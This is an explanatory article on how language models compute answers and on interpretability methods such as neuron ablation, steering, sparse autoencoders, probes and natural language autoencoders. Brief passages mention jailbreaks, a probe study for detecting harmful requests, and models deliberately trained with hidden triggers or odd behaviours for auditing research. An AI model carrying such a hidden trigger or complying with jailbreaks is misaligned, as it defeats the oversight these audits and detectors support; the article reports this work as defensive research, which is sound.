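# How Millions of Artificial Neurons Produce a Language Model's Answers: What Has Been Explained and What Has Not

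## What happens inside a language model when it answers?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one word or piece of a word at a time, and for each piece it runs all the text so far through a long, fixed sequence of calculations. An artificial neural network performs these calculations. It consists of many simple units, called neurons, connected by billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use networks of this kind, and nearly all such networks follow a design called the transformer, introduced in 2017.

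Each step of the arithmetic is understood. Several companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can repeat the computation and record every intermediate number. But nobody can fully explain why the computation produces a fluent, apt and rather person-like reply. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn this, and called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Researchers in the field of interpretability are trying to find an explanation.

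### From a prompt to the next token

The unfinished sentence "The secretary near the cars" can continue with "has" but not "have", even though the plural noun "cars" comes right before the gap. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used sentences of this type to study Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights Meta has published. This section uses that model's dimensions to follow the sentence through it.

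A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters in English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each token has a number in the model's fixed vocabulary of 128,256 entries. Suppose the sentence comes to five tokens, one per word.

The model then looks up each token's number in a table called the embedding, which holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. Each list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. At this point, the vector for "cars" is the same in every sentence.

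From here on each of the five positions has its own running vector, the residual stream. The network consists of 32 blocks stacked one after another, and each block changes the running vectors only by adding to them. Arora and colleagues write the rule like this:

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the vector after block i, a(i) is what the block's attention part adds and m(i) is what its MLP layer adds. (MLP stands for "multilayer perceptron", an old name for a plain neural network.) A normalisation step first rescales each part's input to a standard size. Some models normalise more often. Google's Gemma 3, for example, also normalises each part's output before adding it to the vector (*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026).

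Attention is the only step at which positions exchange information. Without it, the vector at "cars" could not contain anything about "secretary". Each block has 32 attention heads that work in parallel. At "cars", a head compares the vector there with the vectors at every position so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up transformed copies of the vectors. If a head gives most of the weight to "secretary", it moves information from that position to "cars", possibly including the fact that the noun is singular. For text, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) compares this to reading.

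The MLP layer comes next. It processes each position separately and contains the neurons, 14,336 in every block of this model.

After the last block, the model uses the vector at the final position to predict the next token. It multiplies the vector by one more table, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for each of the 128,256 entries in the vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises the number e to the power of each one and divides each result by the total. The relative probability of two tokens therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If "has" scores 15 and "have" scores 12, "has" is e³, or about twenty, times as likely. The surrounding software then picks a token, either by taking the most likely one or drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, a step known as sampling.

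The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again, now with six tokens. In practice, it keeps the intermediate results for the earlier positions, which saves time without changing the result. An answer of 300 words takes several hundred rounds. Chat works the same way. The software puts special markers around the user's message to show where it ends and where the assistant's reply begins, and the model continues from there until it produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

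### One neuron

A neuron in a current model has three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream is wide. Two of them, usually named "gate" and "up", determine how strongly the neuron responds. The third, its output vector, determines what it contributes. With x for the normalised residual vector at one position, the neuron computes

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

and then adds activation × output vector to the residual stream. The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and summing the products. The sum is large and positive when two arrows point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. SiLU, which some papers call Swish, is the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It leaves a large positive number almost as it was and turns a large negative one into almost nothing, so the gate acts roughly like a valve.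 Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, put it in terms of directions: the neuron detects two directions in the residual stream and writes a vector along one output direction.

Here is an example with made-up numbers and three dimensions instead of 4,096. Let x = (2, 1, −1), gate = (1, 0.5, −0.5) and up = (0.5, 1, 0). Then gate · x = 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, and up · x = 1 + 1 = 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is 2.86 × 2, or about 5.7. If the output vector is (0, 0.1, −0.2), the neuron adds about (0, 0.57, −1.14) to the residual stream.

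The effect on the answer depends on all the computation that follows. In the simplest case, the neuron is in the last block and its contribution goes straight to the unembedding (ignoring the final normalisation). If the unembedding vector for "has" is (0, 1, −1), the logit for "has" goes up by 0.57 + 1.14, or about 1.7. This makes "has" about five and a half times as likely as before, relative to any word whose logit doesn't change.

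The neuron's output vector is fixed after training, but its activation varies and can be negative. With gate · x at 3 and up · x at −2, the activation is −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its output vector, which here would count against "has". With gate · x at −3 and up · x at 2 or −2, the valve is nearly shut and the activation is only about 0.28 in size.

The sign of a neuron's activation matters in real models too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in block 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. When the neuron's gate is open, its activations are all negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

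Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a stranger case in *GLUScope*, a tool for looking up such neurons. One neuron in the last block of the open model OLMo-7B has an output vector close to the direction for "again". In 67.7% of cases, its gate value is positive and its "up" value is negative, and the strongest of these activations tend to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "later". The link to "again" appears only when both values are negative, which happens 17% of the time. The two negatives multiply to a small positive activation, and the strongest of these often occur where "again" is the right next word, as after "once". Because these activations are small, a search for the neuron's largest activations overall would have missed the link.

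Older networks used a simpler neuron with one input vector, and many of them set any negative result to zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed the gated form with SiLU. Llama and many other models adopted it because it performed better, so the neuron's design is partly a product of trial and error. Gemma uses a similar function, GELU, in place of SiLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which studies why the gated form performs better, describes the reason as still poorly understood.

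The word "neuron" is borrowed from biology, but little should be inferred from it. A nerve cell is a living cell that fires pulses over time and changes its connections as it does so. A neuron in a language model is a short calculation that the computer repeats at each token position, using weights that stay the same throughout the conversation.

### Counting neurons

A model's neuron count is its number of blocks times the neurons in each block. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. According to the architecture printout that Ji published, Gemma 3 27B has 62 blocks of 21,504, or 1,333,248 in total, not counting a separate network that handles images. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a more recent model for personal devices, gives 52 blocks of 19,968, or a little over a million in total.

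A model has far more parameters than neurons, because each neuron has three vectors of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, and all the neurons together have about 5.6 billion, or 70% of the model's 8.03 billion parameters. The rest are mostly in attention and in the embedding and unembedding tables. The table below compares neuron and parameter counts. The Qwen sizes and the Llama 8B total come from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), and the Gemma total comes from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

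| Model | Blocks | Neurons per block | Neurons in all | Weights belonging to neurons | Parameters in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 4,864 | 116,736 | 0.31 billion | 0.49 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 12,288 | 442,368 | 5.4 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 5.6 billion | 8.0 billion |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (language part) | 52 | 19,968 | 1,038,336 | 20.7 billion | 27.8 billion |
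| Gemma 3 27B (language part) | 62 | 21,504 | 1,333,248 | 21.5 billion | 27.0 billion |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 | 330 billion | 405 billion |

The count is less clear-cut for "mixture-of-experts" models, which divide each MLP layer into many small ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 blocks with 128 experts of 768 neurons each, about 4.7 million neurons in total. For each token, it uses eight experts per block, or about 295,000 neurons, which is fewer than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B uses.

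Activations are a third quantity, and they depend on the prompt. Every neuron takes a new value at every token position, so our five-token sentence produces about 2.3 million activations in Llama 3.1 8B before the model writes a word.

### Where the weights come from

Training sets the 12,288 weights of each of these neurons, and no engineer chooses them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the developers to gardeners, who water a tomato plant without knowing how it grows. Training starts from random weights and runs in two stages.

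Pretraining is the first and much longer stage of training. The model receives a snippet of text and computes probabilities for the next token. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "has" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.25 it would be 1.39. The program uses calculus to find, for every weight at once, the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss, and it nudges all the weights accordingly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. If a neuron ends up promoting singular verbs after singular subjects, that is because nudges in that direction lowered the loss, not because anyone assigned it that role.

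A pretrained model continues text of any kind, so it might follow a question with more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies. They also score replies the model writes and adjust its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Like pretraining, post-training changes the model only by making small adjustments to a very large number of weights at once.

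Post-training seems to produce new behaviour by reusing functions the neurons already have. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they compared each neuron in several models before and after further training. The models had learned narrow, deliberately planted behaviours, such as a hidden trigger, so the finding may not fully apply to the much broader training that makes an assistant.

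### Why the full record is not an explanation

Llama 3.1 8B performs more than seven billion multiplications to produce one token. A complete and correct printout of them would, in one sense, explain the word "has", because anybody who worked through it would arrive at that word. But they still wouldn't know which of the numbers mattered, and they couldn't predict what the model would have written after "The secretaries near the cars" without doing the whole calculation again. Quanta Magazine similarly notes that any neuroscientist would envy having the full set of weights and activations, but that this data is of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

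The weights look more promising than the activations because they stay the same for every prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the ambition of reading the weights like a computer program and two obstacles to doing so. First, a single neuron tends to take part in several unrelated computations, depending on context, probably because the network packs more features into its vectors than the vectors have dimensions. Second, because all parts of the network communicate through the same crowded residual stream, the weights show strong connections between some pairs of parts that do nothing useful or are never used on real text. A reader of the weights would mistake such a connection for part of the mechanism.

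People want a much shorter explanation of "has". To give an example with invented details, an attention head might carry the information that the subject, "secretary", is singular to the last position, where a few dozen neurons respond to it and make singular verbs more likely. This explanation leaves out nearly everything in the printout, but it can be tested and found wrong, because it implies that the answer would change if those few dozen neurons were switched off and would hardly change if most others were.

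### Three ways to intervene

Researchers can test such implications directly, because every activation is a number in a computer's memory that they can overwrite while the model runs.

Ablation removes a part's contribution. The researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and observes how the output changes. In the worked example, setting the activation of 5.7 to zero would lower the logit for "has" by 1.7. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cautions that setting activations to zero can disturb the network in ways that never occur in normal use, which is why researchers use averages. Ablation also works on a large scale. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) took a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its chosen experts to zero at every token. The loss rose by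 only 2.9%. However, inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the test left one always-active expert in each block intact, so the model was using somewhat more than the remaining 7.8%.

Patching overwrites activations in one run of the model with activations saved from a previous run on another input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For example, a researcher could run the model on "The secretaries near the cars", save the activations of some group of neurons, and insert them while the model runs on "The secretary near the cars". If the model then assigns a higher probability to "have" than to "has", those neurons carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural, whereas ablation could only have shown that they matter in some way.

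Steering changes what a model writes by pushing an activation up or down or by adding a vector to the residual stream. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from 2026, documents an extreme version. The website's makers asked Qwen3-8B "Who are you?" twice for each of its 442,368 neurons, once with the neuron's output vector added to the residual stream and once with it subtracted. Without steering, Qwen3-8B introduces itself as a language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 steered replies, about 4%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

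The experiment shows that one fixed vector, if large enough, can redirect a whole answer, but not that Qwen3-8B has a smallpox neuron. The added vector was between half and one and a quarter times as long as the typical residual vector at that point, so a single neuron's output could outweigh much of what the rest of the network had put there. Steering alone cannot show whether the neuron has anything to do with viruses in ordinary use. Another language model sorted the replies, and no person checked its labels.

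### What would count as explaining an answer

Researchers have partly explained why the joint activity of hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons produces coherent, appropriate text in the voice of a helpful person. An explanation can be partial in several largely unrelated ways.

An explanation may cover only a few behaviours. Even an excellent account of verb agreement can leave entirely unexplained how the model writes a letter of condolence. An explanation may also cover only a few inputs for a given behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested agreement on sentences from four templates, and the *Neuron Persona Library* used a single question. Or it may cover only part of the computation. When Arora and colleagues score how much each neuron contributed to an answer, they hold the attention proportions fixed at the values from that run. The scores can then identify the neurons that favoured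 "has", but they do not explain why a head drew on "secretary" rather than "cars".

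## Why did single neurons seem unreadable, and what do learned features offer instead?

One way to shorten the printout would be to write down what each of a model's neurons does. This only works if each neuron does one thing that a person can describe, and many neurons seem to do several. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In the image-recognition network Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Its activation alone doesn't show which of the four kinds of text the model is processing.

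### The findings of 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI tried to automatically explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-4 read snippets of text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

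The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of those neurons as not very interesting. The other scores could be low because the neurons are polysemantic, but also because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

Even the high scores were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used new sentences to test 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and only half of the phrases it responded to fitted the explanation. The neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. OpenAI's scoring had missed such errors because each score relied on ten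 snippets, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". A random snippet will hardly ever contain "2001", so the wrong explanation can still get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues also patched the neurons and found little or no sign that the model used them to represent the concepts in their explanations.

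In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic proposed studying learned features instead of single neurons. They trained a second network to rewrite the activations of a one-layer model's 512 neurons in terms of 4,096 features. One of the researchers then rated neurons and features without knowing which was which. The ratings covered the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

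This test was small and its only rater was also an author, but an automated test supported its result. Claude read an explanation of a feature or neuron and judged which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Five features in two dimensions

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A feature here is a property, such as "this text is Korean", that a network represents as a direction in the space of its activations. According to the hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active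 all the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

For example, a network could store five features (Korean, citations, dialogue, recipes and code) as arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product (the multiply-and-sum step from the neuron formula) of the stored vector with that feature's arrow. For arrows of length 1, this equals the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbouring arrows overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. To remove this overlap, the network adds a bias of −0.31 and sets anything below zero to zero.

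| Feature | Angle | Dot product, Korean active | Result | Dot product, Korean and dialogue active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Citations | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Dialogue | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Recipes | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Code | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only Korean is active, the network detects Korean and no other feature. Its reading of 0.69 is too low, but later weights can scale it up to 1. When Korean and dialogue are both active, their arrows, which are 144 degrees apart, largely cancel, and the sum points along the citations arrow between them. The network therefore misses both features and wrongly detects citations. Five of the ten possible pairs fail this way, while the five pairs of neighbouring arrows are read correctly.

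So superposition works only if the features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. If each of the five is active half the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in 81% of cases. If each is active 1% of the time, that happens in about one case in a thousand. Real models also have far more dimensions. Two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 in this example.

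The example also shows why single neurons would look confusing. Suppose the two stored numbers are the activations of two neurons, one for each axis. The neuron on the horizontal axis has an activation of 1 for Korean and 0.31 for both citations and code. Someone who looked up the texts that activate it would find three unrelated subjects.

Superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe, though, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Bricken and colleagues illustrate another cause with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on for one kind only, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for two kinds, the model always guesses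 between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would favour the second arrangement because its loss is lower, so the neuron would be polysemantic without any superposition.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their findings applied to real networks. In 2026, some researchers argued that the field had misinterpreted neurons and didn't need superposition to explain them.

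### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are overlapping directions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature in its dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from f:

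f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, as in the five-arrow example. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b and c are biases, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of them to make this loss small:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so that most entries of f are zero, and λ balances the two. Some later SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries. No one specifies the features in advance. A person or a language model labels them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

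Recovering 4,096 numbers from 512 is normally impossible. It becomes possible if nearly all of the 4,096 are zero, which is why the method depends on sparse features. But the sparsity penalty can also favour a wrong answer. In the five-arrow example, Korean and dialogue together produce exactly the same vector as citations at a strength of 0.62. Both descriptions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for Korean and dialogue, the true description, and only 0.62λ for citations, so the false description has the lower loss.

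An SAE rebuilds the vector it takes in, so its features describe what the model has represented at one point. A transcoder has the same two parts, but it takes in what an MLP layer receives and predicts what the layer will add to the residual stream. Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons, and researchers can trace how one feature contributes to another through the layer. The attribution graphs of 2025 rely on this.

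### Dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4

A one-layer model is far smaller than a commercial one, and in 2023 nobody knew whether SAEs would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token.

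One feature in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages, and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE on text alone. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

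Features for computer code allow a stricter test, because a program either contains an error or doesn't. One feature responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs. It also responded to division by zero and other programming errors, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers turned this feature up, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model gave the result that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. Another feature responded to functions that add. When the researchers activated it on a function that multiplies, the model gave the result for 1 and 2 as 3 instead of 2, and described the function as returning a sum.

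Most of these features didn't closely match any single neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that for 82% of the features sampled, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The experiments are good evidence that SAEs can find directions that the model uses in understandable ways. But the researchers picked these examples because they were clear, so we can't tell from them how much of the model such features cover.

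### What the features miss

The three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, which means that their reconstructions had at most 35% of the squared error that would come from always guessing the average activation. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Researchers test how much the missing part matters by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and letting the model continue from there. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) did this with a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The reconstruction preserved 98.2% of performance by one common measure, but by another it made GPT-4 as poor at predicting text as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

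Both figures are correct. The first compares the damage with that from setting the whole residual stream to zero, which is so severe that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. A reply to Bushnaq in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, an online thread on this problem, gives an example with plausible numbers. If a model's loss is 2, and rises to 3 with the SAE in place and to 13 with the activations at zero, the SAE has "recovered" 10 of 11 units, or 91%. But an extra unit of loss means that the model gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability on average, which is much worse for a language model. That loss comes from a single SAE at a single layer, and following features through the network requires many.

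Another problem is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. With a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as text. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 they found many more. They call this feature splitting. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. They suspect that the model has some ideal set of fine-grained features, and that a smaller dictionary gives a blurred view of it. If they're wrong, there may be no correct number of features to find.

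Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for words that begin with S and a specific one for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but training penalizes two active features more than one. Training can therefore add the general feature's direction to the specific feature and leave the general one inactive on that word. A researcher who used the general feature to detect words that begin with S would then miss "short" and have no obvious reason to suspect the error.

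A readable feature may also reflect the text more than the model. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The SAE still found many features that responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". But the team couldn't make sense of the rest, whereas the trained model had features for Hebrew text and DNA sequences, among others. They also point out that the SAE receives no information about what the rest of the model does with an activation, so if a feature that responds to Hebrew also makes Hebrew characters more likely, that effect can't simply come from a pattern in the SAE's training text.

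### The comparison with simple probes

The most influential setback for SAEs came from a practical test in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful user requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. They expected SAE features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the examples. They tested this on new datasets, new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests), and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous text in capitals.

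The linear probe scored over 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples well. About twenty features together could, but they did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what DeepMind's team had predicted. Linear probes that used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did somewhat worse, so the reconstruction had lost some relevant information. The team then gave research on SAEs a lower priority.

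This result doesn't prove that SAEs find the wrong features. "Harmful intent" may be a fuzzy mixture of many things in the model rather than a single concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility, and they say that no single negative result would have changed their minds. They were more troubled by how few tasks anyone had found where SAEs clearly beat simpler methods.

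Defenders of SAEs reply that a probe can only find what someone already thought to look for. SAEs need no labels, so they can reveal things nobody expected. In DeepMind's own project, for example, one of the best features for telling harmful requests from harmless ones turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed the data before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, found that simpler methods could uncover such flaws about as well. SAEs did better on some individual datasets in that paper, and a related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that better SAEs may yet prove useful.

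Bushnaq raises a more basic problem that better training wouldn't fix. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals by their values on fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model look up facts about elephants and read the "elephant" direction. Others read "size", which also applies to houses. One can write the activation as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding both would count everything twice. So no single dictionary can contain all the directions the model uses. A critic in the thread replied that the attributes are then the real units, and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination. Bushnaq answered that a description in attributes alone would make the part that stores facts about elephants as hard to read as a list of neurons. How often real models are like this is an open question.

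Researchers still used SAEs in 2026, but more as one tool among several than as a complete list of a model's concepts. Anthropic has used SAE features to check the results of a newer method, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, announced more SAEs in May, in a post by Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. Doubts have also continued, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that a growing number of negative results raises the question of whether SAEs recover meaningful features at all.

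### Describing an activation in prose

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a newer method that uses two language models, rather than a dictionary, to translate an activation into English and back. Both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one residual-stream vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original vector from the description alone.

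The two models are first trained on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance after the first stage and 60% to 80% after the full training.

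Descriptions of this kind have helped researchers find things they weren't looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which made the team suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

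Researchers can also edit a description and check whether the model's output changes to match. In one test, Claude was completing a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a vector from each version of the description, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then often ended the new line with "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time.

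Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an automated investigator had to find out why a deliberately mistrained model behaved oddly. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used these descriptions and in less than 3% when it used other tools, including SAEs.

But the descriptions often contain false statements. One for the carrot rhyme included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and that statements which recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for statements about the text, which anyone can check, because there is no such check for statements about what the model was planning.

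Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the description is true. Similarly, a library's shelf mark leads to exactly one book without describing its contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that nothing in the training goal requires a description to be readable or true, but they found some evidence that the meaning matters. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models aren't relying on a code hidden in the wording. Deleting true statements also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was too noisy to tell which individual statements were true.

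Later work supports part of the objection. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained such pairs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Every test score improved at first, but with longer training the descriptions got worse at revealing a book's historical period or how the model had solved a maths problem, even as the reconstructions kept improving. A more accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a more useful description. Rewarding true statements in a short final stage made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing so for too long made them vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, slowed the growth of false statements by changing the reconstruction goal so that a description has to fit a range of possible activations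 instead of just one.

Despite these problems, Bazzani and Mossing describe the method as common in audits of models before release. Auditors might want it because it can evidently reveal information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use when asked directly. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to name a writer's native language, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the writer's essay, for most phrasings of the question.

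Even a perfectly accurate description would apply to only one vector at one token position. It could show that the vector after "The secretary near the cars" represents a singular subject, but not which neurons put that information there or how they made "has" more likely than "have".

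## Can single neurons be read after all?

We can explain why certain neurons made "has" more likely than "have" only if we can tell what those neurons do. After the results of 2023, most interpretability researchers stopped trying to read neurons and turned to learned features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up too early, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. His own earlier work had helped persuade them to give up. He co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and later worked at OpenAI on the 2023 project whose explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons mostly scored poorly.

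Its most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons' poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The two signs have opposite effects on the output and often occur in different texts. An example is the OLMo neuron whose negative activations tend to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and whose positive ones often come where "again" is the right next word. This neuron has two jobs, one at each pole, so counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look somewhat better. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent,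 only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

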